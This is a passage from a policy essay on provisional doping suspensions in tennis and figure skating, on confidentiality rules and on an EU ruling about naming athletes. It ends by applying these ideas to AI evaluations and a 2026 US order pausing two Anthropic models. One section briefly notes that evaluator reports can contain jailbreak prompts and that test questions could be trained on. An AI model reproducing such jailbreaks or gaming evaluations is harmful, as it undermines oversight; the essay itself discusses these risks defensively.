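Much of the checking happened after Sinner had returned to play. Between the notices and the charge on 30 May, the ITIA interviewed him and his team and took advice from two scientists. Three experts eventually found the explanation plausible, and one, Jean-François Naud of the Montreal laboratory, rated its likelihood as "really high". The agency accepted the explanation after its investigation, according to the ITIA's *Independent tribunal rules No Fault or Negligence* (2024), and in August the tribunal found no fault.

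ANSA's *Tennis* (2024) reported that WADA appealed that outcome to CAS. WADA and Sinner settled in February 2025, when Sinner accepted a three-month ban. Hovell's forecast of no ban was right about the first decision but wrong about the final result. This can happen whenever a tribunal has to predict in the first days of a case how it will end.

### Iga Swiatek

Iga Swiatek, a former world number one from Poland, found it harder to get her suspension lifted because at first she could not explain her positive test. She gave a sample on 12 August 2024, before the Cincinnati Open, and the laboratory found trimetazidine, a heart drug banned for athletes at all times. ITIA's *Decision of the International Tennis Integrity Agency* (2024) gives a day-by-day account.

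The ITIA notified and suspended her on 12 September. She denied the violation and asked for the B sample to be tested, which confirmed the finding on 19 September. On 22 September she applied to have the suspension lifted. She argued that the drug must have come from contamination, but could not say what had been contaminated. The ITIA replied three days later that she had not met any of the grounds.

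Late on 26 September, Swiatek submitted new evidence. Experts she had hired had tested the products she was using and found trimetazidine in melatonin tablets that she had bought in Poland and took for jet lag. She said she had taken two or three of them a few hours before giving the sample. Her case eventually included hair tests, receipts from Polish pharmacies, and reports on the tablets from laboratories in Paris and Strasbourg.

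The ITIA arranged its own tests rather than rely on Swiatek's. A laboratory in Salt Lake City that specialises in contaminated products was to analyse the opened container and a sealed one from the same batch. The agency tried to buy a sealed container, but none was available and the manufacturer never replied, so it used one that Swiatek's side had found and checked the batch number and seal. On 3 October the tribunal chair said he would wait for the results, which he expected by 9 October.

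The results came a day later. Both containers held contaminated tablets, and the highest concentrations were inside the crushed pills, which suggested that the tablets had been contaminated in the factory. The amount was also consistent with the trace in Swiatek's urine. The ITIA dropped its opposition that day, and the chair lifted the suspension in the evening because a contaminated product was likely involved. Swiatek had been suspended for 22 days. She missed tournaments in Seoul and Beijing, and the deadline for entering a third in Wuhan.

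The evidence of contamination was enough to lift her suspension, but the ITIA decided that she still bore some fault because she could have chosen a melatonin product tested for prohibited substances, or had her own tested. She accepted a one-month ban in November and got credit for the 22 days she had already been suspended. In January 2025, RNZ (2025) reported that WADA had reviewed the file and saw no scientific grounds for an appeal.

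The same application would be less straightforward under the 2027 Code. Swiatek would have to show that her case was likely to end in no fault or a reprimand, and it ended in neither. But the rules allowed the ITIA to go as low as a reprimand, and athletes in earlier contaminated-medicine cases had received lighter penalties than hers. With "likely" set below the balance of probability, a panel might still have let her play.

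### Does a quick release depend on money?

Other players noticed how fast these two cases moved. Brabners' *How to negotiate sport sponsorship agreements* reports that Simona Halep, also a former number one, felt her own case had been "judged differently". She received a four-year ban, which CAS later cut to nine months. The law firm adds that some players wait months for a tribunal to hear their challenge to a provisional suspension.

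Less famous players can fare much worse. A player named Gatica tested positive for the steroid boldenone in Bogotá in April 2022, and her provisional suspension began on 17 June. According to *Independent tribunal clears players*, it lasted until a tribunal heard the case in December 2023 and accepted that contaminated meat was the source. The tribunal decided that the violation was not her fault, but she had already spent about 18 months out of the sport.

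Nikola Bartunkova, a Czech 18-year-old whose best ranking was 226, is the closest comparison to Swiatek. She also tested positive for trimetazidine, which came from a contaminated supplement. ITIA's *Czech tennis player provisionally suspended* dates her notice to 16 April 2024, the day before Sinner's second notice. The agency decided her case nearly seven months later, on 11 November.

The tennis authorities reply that the same rules apply to everyone and that outcomes differ because the evidence differs. ANSA reported that Karen Moorhouse, who leads the ITIA, defended its handling of the Sinner case by saying it had followed WADA's rules. The agency says in the foreword to its *Annual Review 2024* that it takes the same care over a case whatever the player's ranking. According to the ITIA's account in ABC News' *Why did Iga Swiatek get a one-month doping ban?*, Swiatek returned early because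 she quickly offered a believable explanation and had tests to support it.

Some evidence supports this. The agency opposed Swiatek's first application despite her fame, and it insisted on its own laboratory test while she missed tournaments. The tribunal can also move quickly for a little-known player. Nicolas Zanellato, a Brazilian on the lower-tier Challenger circuit, tested positive for boldenone and was suspended from 12 August 2024. He appealed on 20 August, blaming a contaminated steak, and got a hearing date two days later, according to EssentiallySports' *Days after Jannik Sinner's controversial doping ban*. EssentiallySports is a fan site, however, so its report is weak evidence for a legal timetable.

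But the reply omits the cost of producing a good explanation. The burden is on the player, who therefore pays for the search. Swiatek hired experts and had her products tested within two weeks of the notice, while her lawyers argued the application. Sinner's lawyers filed on the day of each notice, which few players could arrange without a legal team already in place. A player with less money might have just as good an explanation but take months to find and prove it. Speed also helps in tennis because the ITIA does not announce a suspension if the player challenges it promptly and wins.

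Luck also played a part. Sinner's coach knew he had bought a clostebol spray, so nobody had to search for the source. Swiatek still had some of the tablets. A player who suspects a steak but has eaten all of it can't have it tested, however much money they have. The long cases also don't prove that the tribunal was slow, since a player may have applied late to have the suspension lifted, or never applied. There are too few cases to separate the effect of money from that of a simple story and surviving evidence.

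The objection is strongest as a criticism of who has to investigate. The Professional Tennis Players Association has responded with a programme of legal help for players. It presents the programme in *Pioneering legal representation in tennis*, which opens with the example of Sinner's same-day applications. A lawyer can make sure an application goes in on time, but someone still has to pay for the laboratory work. The lower standard of proof in the 2027 Code may help poorer athletes a little, since they can succeed with a less complete case, but they will still need concrete evidence.

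## Irreparable harm and the Valieva decision

An athlete who wants a mandatory suspension lifted must show one of a short list of grounds. CAS applies a more open test when a party to an ordinary appeal asks for temporary relief, such as an order putting a ban on hold until the hearing. Under Rule R37 of its procedural code, the arbitrators must consider irreparable harm, the chance of success and the balance of interests.

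Harm is irreparable if winning the case later would not make up for it. Missing an Olympic final is irreparable because a federation can't restage it, whereas it can repay a wrongly collected fine. Applicants don't have to prove their case yet, but they must show that it has a reasonable chance of success. The balance of interests is between what the applicant would lose without the order and what the other side would lose because of it. CAS arbitrators generally expect an applicant to satisfy all three conditions, so a skater about to miss the only Olympics of her career gets no relief if her appeal is hopeless.

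The Code's grounds for lifting a suspension do not include this kind of harm, so the CAS panel in Alex Wilson's case treated the approaching Tokyo Games as irrelevant. An open test lets arbitrators respond to situations that the drafters of a list did not foresee. But it makes decisions harder to predict, and it favours the athletes with the most to lose. A favourite for gold can point to a bigger loss than a skater ranked thirtieth, even if the evidence against them is identical.

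In February 2022, less than seven months after the Wilson award, another CAS panel took irreparable harm into account in a case about a mandatory suspension. It let Kamila Valieva, a 15-year-old Russian figure skater, compete at the Winter Olympics in Beijing despite a positive test.

### A result that arrived during the Games

Valieva gave the sample at the Russian championships in St Petersburg, on the day she won the women's free skate. It contained trimetazidine, the heart drug later found in Iga Swiatek's melatonin tablets. Trimetazidine is a non-specified substance, so suspension was mandatory. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's final award in her case, *CAS 2023/A/9451 Association Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA) v Ms Kamila Valieva*, includes a chronology of the laboratory's work.

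| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 December 2021 | Valieva gives the sample |
| 29 December | The sample reaches the laboratory in Stockholm |
| 30 December to 10 January | The laboratory closes for the holidays |
| 11 January 2022 | The screening test is positive |
| 12 to 20 January | Three attempts to confirm the result fail quality control |
| 4 February | The Olympics open |
| 6 and 7 February | Valieva skates in the team event, which the Russians win |
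| 7 February | The laboratory reports an adverse analytical finding |
| 8 February | The Russian agency, RUSADA, notifies and suspends her |
| 9 February | RUSADA's disciplinary committee lifts the suspension |
| 14 February | A CAS panel refuses to reinstate it |

A screening test only identifies samples that may contain a prohibited substance. The laboratory must confirm the result with a separate procedure before it can report a positive. In Valieva's case, the laboratory had already validated its confirmation method, but the runs failed because the reference material, a known quantity of the drug used for comparison, produced misshapen peaks on the chart. After the third failure, the laboratory decided to develop a new method, which it finished validating on the day it reported the finding.

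During the Games, RUSADA said the laboratory had blamed the delay on a wave of Covid-19 among its staff. WADA noted that RUSADA had not marked the sample as a priority. The failed method seems to have mattered more than either, since eighteen days passed between the third failed run and the report. Illness may have slowed the work on a new method, and a priority label might have brought the first run forward, but neither would explain why the old method stopped working.

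The delay hurt both Valieva and her rivals. If the first confirmation run had succeeded, the laboratory might have reported the result around 17 January, more than two weeks before the opening ceremony. Valieva would have had time to look for the source of the drug and get a hearing. The Russian team could also have replaced her before the team event.

Valieva blamed contamination from her grandfather's heart medicine. When RUSADA asked the laboratory for the drug's concentration, the laboratory estimated 2.1 nanograms per millilitre but warned that its method could establish only that the drug was present, not how much. A trace that small could have come from accidental contact or from the end of a deliberate course of the drug.

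### Why the panel let her skate

The International Olympic Committee (IOC), the International Skating Union (ISU) and WADA appealed against the lifting of the suspension. A temporary Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) panel for the Games dismissed the appeals the day before the women's individual event began. In a short statement of reasons, CAS stressed "the very limited facts of this case" and called the circumstances exceptional.

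The panel began its argument with Valieva's age. Anyone under 16 is a protected person under the Code, because a child may not understand what the rules prohibit. The 2021 Code treats protected persons more leniently. Among other things, they can establish that they bore no fault without showing how the substance entered their body, and if they were not significantly at fault, the penalty can be as low as a reprimand. But the Code has no special rule on provisionally suspending them.

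The panel saw this silence as a gap. It thought a mandatory suspension could be harsher on a child than the eventual penalty, which made little sense given the Code's leniency elsewhere. It therefore treated the suspension of a protected person as optional, which allowed it to weigh fairness, proportionality and irreparable harm, as R37 would have allowed in an ordinary appeal.

On balance, the panel sided with Valieva. Missing the Olympics would cause her harm that no later ruling could repair. She had not tested positive in Beijing, and nobody had yet decided whether she was at fault. The panel also gave weight to the late notice, which was not her doing and had left her to prepare a defence during the Games.

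WADA rejected the panel's reasoning. On the day of the decision, it said the Code allows no exceptions to mandatory suspension for protected persons, including minors. After reading the full award, WADA (2022) accused the panel of having "re-written the Code" to make mandatory suspensions optional for this group. It added that the drafters had never intended this and that nobody had proposed it in three rounds of consultation.

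WADA has the better argument on the text of the Code. A rule that applies to every athlete also applies to a 15-year-old, so the Code covered her case, even if the panel disliked the result. The drafters wrote several exceptions for protected persons and could have written one here. The panel's best point is that excluding a child from the Olympics, when her final penalty might be a reprimand, would punish her far more heavily than the drafters of those exceptions intended.

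The late notice is a good reason to sympathize with Valieva, but a weaker reason to lift a suspension. The laboratory's delay left her little time to prove contamination, but it didn't make contamination more likely, and the other skaters were no more responsible for the delay than she was.

The Canadian sports dispute body SDRCC (2022) published a commentary defending the decision as a fair balance of everyone's interests. It also suggested that whether the panel was "correct" would depend on whether Valieva eventually received a reprimand or a ban. That test is too harsh for any interim decision, because a panel has to decide on the evidence it has, and an athlete it sensibly allows to compete may still be banned later.

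### The ban and the new ranking

In January 2023, RUSADA's disciplinary committee found that Valieva had committed a violation but bore no fault. RUSADA itself appealed, as did the ISU and WADA. At CAS, Valieva at first argued that the Stockholm laboratory had broken the analytical rules. She dropped this argument during the hearing, after the experts had given evidence, and accepted that she had committed a violation. The panel then had to decide only whether it had jurisdiction and what the penalty should be.

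CAS banned Valieva for four years on 29 January 2024. According to the Court of Arbitration for Sport's *Kamila Valieva is found to have committed an anti-doping rule violation* (2024), she had not shown on the balance of probability that the violation was unintentional. The panel held that the test for intent is the same for a protected person as for an adult, so an athlete who fails it gets no reduction in the ban for age.

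This holding weakens the Olympic panel's reasoning but doesn't refute it. In February 2022 the panel let Valieva skate partly because she might receive a light penalty. But she could receive one only if she first disproved intent, and she faced the same burden as any adult. The panel could not know whether she would succeed, but it could have asked how likely she was to, which is one of the three considerations in R37.

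The ban ran from 25 December 2021, the date of the sample, so Valieva had just under 23 months left to serve when CAS announced it. She also lost every result since that date, including a European title in 2022 and a silver medal at the Russian championships in 2023. CAS left the sports bodies to work out what the ruling meant for the Olympic results.

The Russians originally won the team event, with the United States second and Japan third, according to the skating site Golden Skate. Teams earn points for each skater's placing, and Valieva had contributed 20 of the Russians' 74 by winning both parts of the women's competition. The ISU deducted those 20 points and left the other teams' scores unchanged. The United States rose to first with 65 points and Japan to second with 63. The Russians fell to third with 54, one point ahead of Canada.

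Canada objected that the skaters who had finished behind Valieva should each move up a place, as they would in an individual event. That would have given Canada two more points and the bronze medal. The main question in the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) case *CAS 2024/A/10354 Canadian Olympic Committee (COC) et al. v. International Skating Union* was whether the ISU should have done this. The Russian Olympic Committee and six of the Russian skaters, including Valieva, challenged the new ranking from the other side in *CAS 2024/A/10355 ROC v. ISU*. CAS dismissed all the appeals, so the ISU's ranking stood.

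### How far annulment can replace suspension

The power to annul a doped athlete's results is one reason why it can be tolerable to let an athlete compete during a dispute, whereas a wrongly excluded athlete has no result to restore. (AI models have no equivalent of annulment, because nobody can undo what people have already done with a model.)

Annulment came late for the rivals in Beijing, and it was incomplete. The IOC held no medal ceremony for the team event at the Games because it might have had to take the gold medals back. The rivals were still waiting for their medals when CAS announced the ban nearly two years after the event, Tétrault-Farber (2024) reported for Reuters in *Russian figure skater Valieva banned for doping, ROC loses Olympic gold*. The IOC welcomed the ruling because the skaters could "finally get their medals", according to *Court of Arbitration for Sport hands Kamila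 Valieva four-year suspension*, an article on the Olympics' own website. But the American and Japanese skaters received them only after the appeals over the ranking, at the Summer Olympics in Paris in August 2024, two and a half years after they had competed.

The American skaters did eventually get a ceremony with a crowd, but their competitors were not there and the public was no longer following the event. Sponsors also pay more for an Olympic champion in the weeks after a win than for one who is awarded the title later through arbitration. Nobody can say how much the skaters lost in this way, so the loss is hard to compensate.

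How well a result can be repaired depends on the type of competition. In a sprint or a ski race against the clock, the athletes behind a disqualified winner can move up. In a tennis tournament, a player who lost to a doped opponent in the first round cannot be put back into the draw, because someone else played the later matches. Where only a fixed number of athletes qualify for the final, a doped finalist takes a place from someone who never gets to compete in it. The organisers in Beijing addressed this in the women's individual event by letting a 25th skater into the free skate, which normally has 24. Valieva finished fourth, so the medal ceremony could go ahead.

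Whichever way a panel decides, somebody therefore suffers irreparable harm, so finding that a suspended athlete would suffer it isn't enough to decide the case. The panel also has to ask how serious and how likely each kind of harm is.

Suppose a panel gives an athlete a 10% chance of being cleared. In ten such cases, suspending everyone would wrongly exclude one athlete, while letting everyone compete would spoil nine events for the rivals. Letting them compete does less harm overall only if one wrongful exclusion is more than nine times as bad as one spoiled event. If the chance of being cleared is 30%, the exclusion only has to be more than about 2.3 times as bad. Annulling results afterwards repairs part of the damage to rivals, which strengthens the case for letting the athlete compete.

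This example shows why a panel can't leave the strength of the athlete's case out of the balance, although the numbers are invented and panels don't work this way. Valieva's case was so weak in February 2022 that the harm to her of missing the Olympics would have had to be many times greater than the harm to her rivals to justify letting her compete. Some people would say that it is for a 15-year-old, but the panel did not explain why it should be.

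### Does the 2027 Code close the gap?

It is unclear whether the 2027 Code rules out the Olympic panel's reasoning. The Code widens the grounds for lifting a mandatory suspension, but none of them depends on age. A panel could still find a gap unless the text expressly says that the list of grounds is complete and covers protected persons. WADA could reply that the drafters knew about the Valieva decision and chose not to add an exception.

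The wider grounds may make the question less important. A panel that has to forecast the outcome of a case will indirectly consider the athlete's age, because protected persons can more easily establish that they bore no fault. Valieva could have argued in February 2022 that a finding of no fault was likely, and RUSADA's committee did reach that finding a year later. A panel might have accepted that argument and let her skate without finding a gap in the rules, or it might have examined the evidence more closely and reached the opposite conclusion, as CAS did in 2024.

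The new deadline for notifying athletes would not have helped Valieva, because it runs from the laboratory's finding, and RUSADA notified her one day after the finding. Nearly all the delay occurred before then, so an athlete in her position could still learn of the finding in the middle of the Games.

### Should the public interest count?

Under R37, arbitrators weigh the applicant's interests against those of the other side. The skaters who finished second and third in Beijing were not parties to the case. The IOC and the ISU could speak for them, but both also had an event to run and reputations to protect.

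In *Public enough*, Walsh, McDermott and Bloodworth (2026) propose one way to bring such people in. They argue that WADA should apply a public interest test whenever it has discretion, including when it decides whether to appeal. WADA resembles a public prosecutor in that governments provide half of its funding and athletes can avoid its authority only by leaving organised sport. Prosecutors in many countries ask whether the evidence is sufficient and whether pursuing the case would serve the public, and the paper argues that WADA should have to do the same and give its reasons.

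The factors Walsh and colleagues propose include the gravity of the violation, the likely penalty, the athlete's age and status as a protected person, and whether a coach or another adult was involved. They complain that WADA explains very little. When it settled with Jannik Sinner in 2025, for example, it defended the three-month ban as fair but did not explain how it had decided to settle.

WADA's decision to appeal against the lifting of Valieva's suspension is the kind of choice the article addresses, though it doesn't discuss provisional suspensions or her case. Her age and the possibility that an adult had given her the drug would have counted against an appeal, while the seriousness of the substance and the effect on the other skaters would have counted in favour. I expect WADA would still have appealed, but it would have had to say openly how much weight it gave to a child's interests.

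The strongest objection is that there is no agreement on whose interests count as the public interest. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that someone would still have to decide whether the public means athletes, fans, federations, agencies or taxpayers, and whose interests come first when they conflict. They also expect that one test would be hard to apply consistently across different legal systems. The test would not have settled the disagreement in Valieva's case, because her supporters could have said that the public interest required protecting a child, and her rivals that it required a clean competition.

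The objection is more serious for mandatory suspensions than for appeals. WADA can already choose whether to appeal, so a test that makes it explain its choice can only help. Mandatory suspensions are meant to leave no choice, and a public interest exception would again put national agencies under pressure to spare their own medal prospects. Drafters who want children treated differently can write an exception for all protected persons, which would apply equally to an Olympic favourite and an unknown 15-year-old.

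## What is kept confidential before a final decision

While a doping case is open, anti-doping rules allow an organisation to keep the case from the public but largely forbid it to keep the evidence from the athlete. The athlete can sometimes still compete without spectators knowing about the suspicion. But athletes need to know what the laboratory found to explain it or apply to have a suspension lifted.

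### What the athlete gets to see

The athlete receives the basic evidence with the notice. Under WADA's 2027 results management standard, this includes the sample collection form and the laboratory's results. If the organisation imposes a suspension, the notice should also include the athlete's right to apply to have it lifted.

The laboratory documentation package is the laboratory's full record in support of its finding. The athlete has to request it from the organisation, not the laboratory, and may have to pay for it under the organisation's rules. An athlete who suspects that the laboratory mixed up two samples or misread a chart needs this package, because the result alone would not reveal either mistake.

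The ITIA's 2026 rules for tennis allow the agency to enclose the package with the notice. In a biological passport case, the agency must enclose the passport file and the experts' joint report, since the case rests on their opinion. A technical, a legal and a medical expert check a positive test, and nobody may tell them whose sample it is. All three must agree that there is a case to answer.

A player's right to see the evidence begins with the notice, so it does not normally cover an atypical finding. The ITIA may tell the player about an atypical finding that could indicate an illness needing urgent treatment, and it must tell the player before confirming the finding to a body that is selecting a team.

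A comment in WADA's standard bars athletes from using documents from someone else's case file in their own defence unless the parties to that case consent. Suppose two cyclists bought tablets from the same batch, and only the first had them tested. To use the test report from the first cyclist's case file, the second would need consent from both the first cyclist and the anti-doping organisation. Published decisions are exempt, and the organisation may use the file to investigate other people.

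This restriction protects the first cyclist's privacy, but it can deprive the second of useful evidence. The 2027 standard partly addresses this for group contamination. If several athletes test positive, apparently because of a shared contaminated source, each athlete's notice should mention this without naming the others. Each athlete then knows that others tested positive too, which may be the most useful fact for the defence.

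### Article 14: who else learns of the case

When an organisation notifies the athlete, Article 14 of the Code requires it to notify the athlete's national agency, the international federation and WADA at the same time. The 2027 Code adds every other anti-doping organisation with a right to appeal. Until the case is public, these bodies may pass the information only to people who need to know, such as staff at the national Olympic committee or the athlete's team.

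The 2027 edition also allows an organisation to delay or withhold the notice to these other bodies if WADA approves in writing. WADA's example is a highly confidential investigation that might implicate one of the recipients. Otherwise, a federation whose officials are under suspicion might learn of the investigation from the notice. The exception does not cover the notice to the athlete.

| | 2021 Code | 2027 Code |
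|---|---|---|
| Naming the athlete before a final decision | Optional, after notice to the athlete and the other bodies | Optional, after the same notices |
| Publishing a violation | Compulsory within 20 days of the final outcome | Compulsory within 20 days of the final outcome, subject to applicable law |
| Minors, protected persons and recreational athletes | Publication optional, and must be proportionate | Publication optional, must be proportionate and must consider the person's best interests |
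| Athlete who committed no violation | Decision and facts published only with consent | Nothing published without consent, with exceptions |
| Athlete who committed a violation but bore no fault | Treated like other violations | Treated like an athlete who committed no violation |

Before a final decision, the organisation may, but does not have to, disclose the athlete's identity, the substance, the nature of the alleged violation and whether a suspension is in place. It generally can't comment on the specific facts of a pending case, although it can explain the procedure and the science in general terms. Article 14 does not prohibit the athlete from discussing the case publicly, and if the athlete or someone close to them does so, the organisation may respond.

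After a final decision that an athlete broke a rule, the organisation must publish the athlete's name, the sport, the rule, any substance involved and the penalty. The information has to stay on its website for a month or until the ban ends, whichever is longer.

The rule for minors covers everyone under 18. An organisation may still name a 15-year-old, but under the 2027 Code it must consider the child's best interests. It may also consider how much transparency matters to the system's credibility, but only in exceptional cases and as a secondary factor.

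The 2027 changes protect cleared athletes less than they first appear to. An organisation may publish without consent if the athlete's identity is already public, if there are compelling circumstances, or if "Consequences have been or are being imposed". It may then disclose only what it needs to explain the outcome. These exceptions help an athlete whose suspension made the news, because the organisation can tell the public that a panel cleared her. But the Code's definition of consequences has included provisional suspensions, so on a literal reading the third exception could apply to any cleared athlete who had served one, even if nobody outside the case knew about it.

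Outsiders will get some information about the unpublished cases. The 2027 Code requires organisations to list each no-fault decision in their annual statistics, without names but with the sport, the substance and whether anyone has appealed. Bodies with a right to appeal receive the decision with full reasons and can request the complete file within 15 days. WADA can therefore challenge a lenient decision even if it is unpublished.

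### How the tennis suspensions became public

Organisations have discretion over what they announce before a final decision, and they use it very differently. In Tennis365's *ITIA CEO insists ‘rules were respected’ in handling of Jannik Sinner, Iga*, the ITIA's Karen Moorhouse said that athletics, where the Athletics Integrity Unit runs the anti-doping programme, announces provisional suspensions immediately, while others, especially team sports, never do. In cycling, the International Testing Agency (ITA) announced the suspensions of Peyroton-Dartet and Grove in 2026 while both riders could still challenge them. Article 14 allows this once the ITA has notified the athlete and the other bodies entitled to notice.

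Tennis compromises by delaying the announcement. According to the ITIA's *What happens in a Tennis Anti-Doping Case?*, the agency waits at least ten days after the notice, then announces the suspension if the player has not challenged it or has challenged it and lost. If the player challenges it within ten days and wins, the agency announces nothing at that point. The ITIA also discloses voluntary suspensions, so a player who tests positive for a specified substance may have to choose between privacy and earning credit towards a later ban.

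Jannik Sinner's two suspensions stayed private because he challenged them promptly and successfully. The public learned of the case only in August 2024, after the tribunal found he bore no fault. By then he had played for about four months while the case was open.

Iga Swiatek's suspension was harder to keep secret because she missed three tournaments. She applied on 22 September 2024, the tenth day after the notice. The limit applies to the application rather than the decision, so the agency could keep the suspension private for all 22 days it lasted. Jersey Evening Post's *Iga Swiatek given one-month ban in latest high-profile doping case to hit* reports that her absences were put down to personal matters and a change of coach. ITIA (2024) announced the case on 28 November, 77 days after the suspension began and the day after she accepted a one-month ban.

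The secrecy added to complaints that tennis treats its stars better than other players. *Pioneering legal representation in tennis* contrasts Sinner's case with that of Tara Moore, a British player then ranked 389th in singles, whose provisional suspension began in May 2022. Flashscore's *Tennis anti-doping agency aiming to 'build trust' after Sinner controversy* reports that Moorhouse made improving trust a priority after the cases raised doubts about the agency's processes.

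Moorhouse replied that the agency had followed its rules. She said people wrongly believed that it announced positive tests, when it actually announced provisional suspensions. Both players had challenged theirs within ten days and won. She had also said in December 2024 that neither case involved intentional doping and that the agency was being open about them, according to BBC's *Are there different approaches to tennis doping cases?*.

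This answers the charge that the ITIA bent its rules for two famous players, but the rule itself can still treat equally innocent players differently. Suppose one player proves her innocent explanation in three weeks, while another needs eight months to prove his because the manufacturer won't answer his letters. Her suspension stays private, but his is public for most of a year. Fans could easily conclude that he is guiltier than she is.

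The rule doesn't depend on a player's ranking, so announcing a low-ranked player's suspension is not evidence of favouritism by itself. ITIA's *American tennis player Jessica Eudovic provisionally suspended under Tennis Anti-Doping Programme* concerns a player whose best singles ranking on the sport's lowest professional tour was 1,104. She had tested positive for a breakdown product of clostebol, the steroid in Sinner's case, and her suspension took effect on 21 November 2025. Comparing her case with Sinner's would show unequal treatment only if she had also won a prompt challenge.

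There is a good case for briefly delaying the announcement of a suspension. If the announcement proves mistaken, a correction won't reach everyone who read the first story, and some sponsors will already have left. Hiding a suspension that is still in force after several weeks is harder to justify. Tournament organisers and ticket buyers want to know why a leading player is missing, and the player has to evade the question or mislead them. When the truth emerges, people have reason to doubt later explanations too.

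Tennis authorities could instead announce any suspension still in force after ten days, even if a challenge was pending. Sinner's suspensions would have stayed private under that rule, while Swiatek's would have become public around 22 September. This would have harmed Swiatek, who did not prove the contamination until twelve days later.

Moorhouse said the ten-day rule might change. The ITIA's guide to the process still contains it, and the 2027 Code leaves the choice to each organisation. But the 2026 tennis rules implement the 2021 Code, so the sport will have to revisit them anyway.

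The new edition might also affect whether a case like Sinner's becomes public at all, because a finding of no fault will no longer require publication. The ITIA could probably still publish without the player's consent, because a player who commits a violation at a tournament automatically loses the results there, even without fault, and that loss counts as a consequence.

### The EU case on naming athletes

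European data protection law also limits what anti-doping organisations may publish. The main case began in October 2021, when four athletes asked two Austrian bodies to remove the athletes' names and sports from their websites. One was the national agency, NADA Austria, which publishes a list of banned athletes with their violations and the dates of their bans. The other was the committee that decides cases, which issues press releases that name the substance. Both bodies refused, and the Austrian data protection authority rejected the athletes' complaints.

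The athletes argued that automatically publishing every professional's name violated the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An Austrian court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU (case C-474/24).

Two advisers to the Court disagreed about publishing names. In an earlier case, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta thought that preventing doping could justify publication (Agence Europe, *Advocate General Ćapeta does not consider national anti-doping authority publishing doped professional*). The Court dismissed that case on procedural grounds in May 2024. In September 2025, Advocate General Dean Spielmann seriously doubted that publishing names to everyone was necessary (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Spielmann*, 2025). He suggested giving the names only to the relevant sports bodies and using pseudonyms online.

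His opinion was not binding, but it cast doubt on a central duty under the Code. Völkerrechtsblog's *Clean Sport, Clouded Rights?* (2025) described the dispute as a conflict between the Code and the GDPR.

In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2026), issued on 14 July, the Court of Justice of the EU held that EU countries may require agencies to publish the names of professional athletes who have broken anti-doping rules. Publication deters doping and lets employers and sponsors learn of a ban that affects them. The Court did not think that anonymous notices, or a list only for sports officials, would work as well.

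But the Court also called publication a serious interference with privacy. It exposes the athlete to public disapproval, and other websites can copy the information and keep it after the agency has deleted the original. An agency must therefore be able to weigh the interests in an individual case before it publishes, considering how serious the violation is and how well known the athlete is. The Court said famous athletes have a special responsibility, so fame makes publication easier to justify.

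The agency must also remove the name by the end of the ban. If an athlete is banned for life, keeping the name online well past the age when anyone could still compete would generally be disproportionate too. The removal deadline conflicts with the Code when an athlete's ban has only a week left, because the Code requires the name to stay online for at least one month. The 2027 Code reduces this conflict by making compulsory publication subject to applicable law, so an agency that can't lawfully publish doesn't break the Code by not publishing.

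Naming the substance can also disclose health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. The Court held that a doping violation is not normally health data, but can become so if the substance, combined with other information, reveals something about the athlete's health. Saying that an athlete tested positive for a heart drug would usually not disclose health data, but adding that she took it for a diagnosed heart condition would.

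All four athletes in the Austrian case had received bans, so the Court did not decide whether an agency may name someone who is only provisionally suspended. Some of its reasoning would still apply, because clubs and sponsors have an interest in knowing that an athlete can't compete. The deterrence argument is weaker before anyone has established a violation, and publicity does more harm if the athlete turns out to be innocent. An EU agency would therefore be wise to weigh the circumstances of each case before naming a suspended athlete.

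The judgment may also help athletes act in time, because it allows them to complain to a data protection authority before publication if there are specific signs that publication is imminent. The ruling concerned a woman with a four-year ban, but the same reasoning would suit a suspended athlete, who has even more reason to prevent publication rather than seek a correction afterwards.

### What could stay secret about an AI model

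The details of a threshold finding about an AI model may be dangerous to publish. Naming a steroid gives other athletes little help in doping, but an evaluator's report on a biological threshold might contain the prompts that made the model useful to a weapon builder, along with its answers. If the finding depends on a jailbreak, publishing the jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would give it to every user. Some of this material should stay secret even after a final decision, whereas in doping the main facts of a proven violation normally become public within 20 days.

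That danger is seldom a reason to keep the evidence from the developer, which already has the model and could look for the same abilities itself. To contest a finding, the developer needs to know which version the evaluator tested, which prompts and software tools were used, how much computing time the model had, and how the evaluator scored its answers. These details are equivalent to the laboratory documentation package in an anti-doping case. A developer that receives an order without full reasons, as Anthropic did in June 2026, has to guess what to rebut or fix.

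Some evidence is harder to share. An evaluator may want to reuse its test questions, and a developer that has seen them could train its next model to do well on them. Anti-doping doesn't have this problem, because an athlete can't spoil a doping test by reading the laboratory's file. A government may also have intelligence about an attacker's plans that it can't disclose without exposing the source. One compromise would be to show such material to a few of the developer's staff, under a duty of confidentiality, or to an independent expert who could rerun the test and report whether the result holds up. Either would be better for the developer than receiving only the conclusion, but its whole technical team still couldn't check the evidence for mistakes.

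Trade secrets mainly justify withholding information from the public and competitors. A dispute could expose how a developer built its safeguards or what its unreleased models can do, and the evaluator may also have commercial methods to protect. The parties could exchange this material confidentially and publish an edited decision, much as an anti-doping organisation can publish a redacted decision if a cleared athlete agrees.

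A deployment pause is much harder to hide. Most people accepted the reasons given for Swiatek missing three tournaments, but users of a popular model notice within minutes that it has stopped working. A developer might pass off an hour-long outage as maintenance, but not an 18-day one. Businesses that rely on the model also need to know whether to wait or switch to a competitor.

An early announcement could name the model and the affected functions, say who ordered the pause, and give the date of the next review. It need not describe the dangerous ability in detail. Even stating the general reason for the pause carries some risk if only part of the service is offline, because attackers then know which ability to look for in the rest. If the finding is later withdrawn, the public should hear that too, for the same reason that the 2027 Code lets an organisation explain the outcome when a cleared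 athlete's name is already known.

A training halt, by contrast, could stay secret for months, since customers keep using the existing models. Secrecy would protect the developer's share price from a finding that might prove mistaken. But if only the developer and its evaluator knew of the halt, nobody else could check whether the developer had stopped or had resumed too early. In sport, WADA and the federation receive the notice at the same time as the athlete, even when the public does not. A confidential training halt would need an outside body that is also notified, with access to the evidence and a right to object.

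## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The order lasted 18 days. The pause was public, but the evidence for it stayed with the US government and a few companies. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the problem was, and lawyers disagreed about whether the department had the authority to issue the order.

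### From the release to the shutdown

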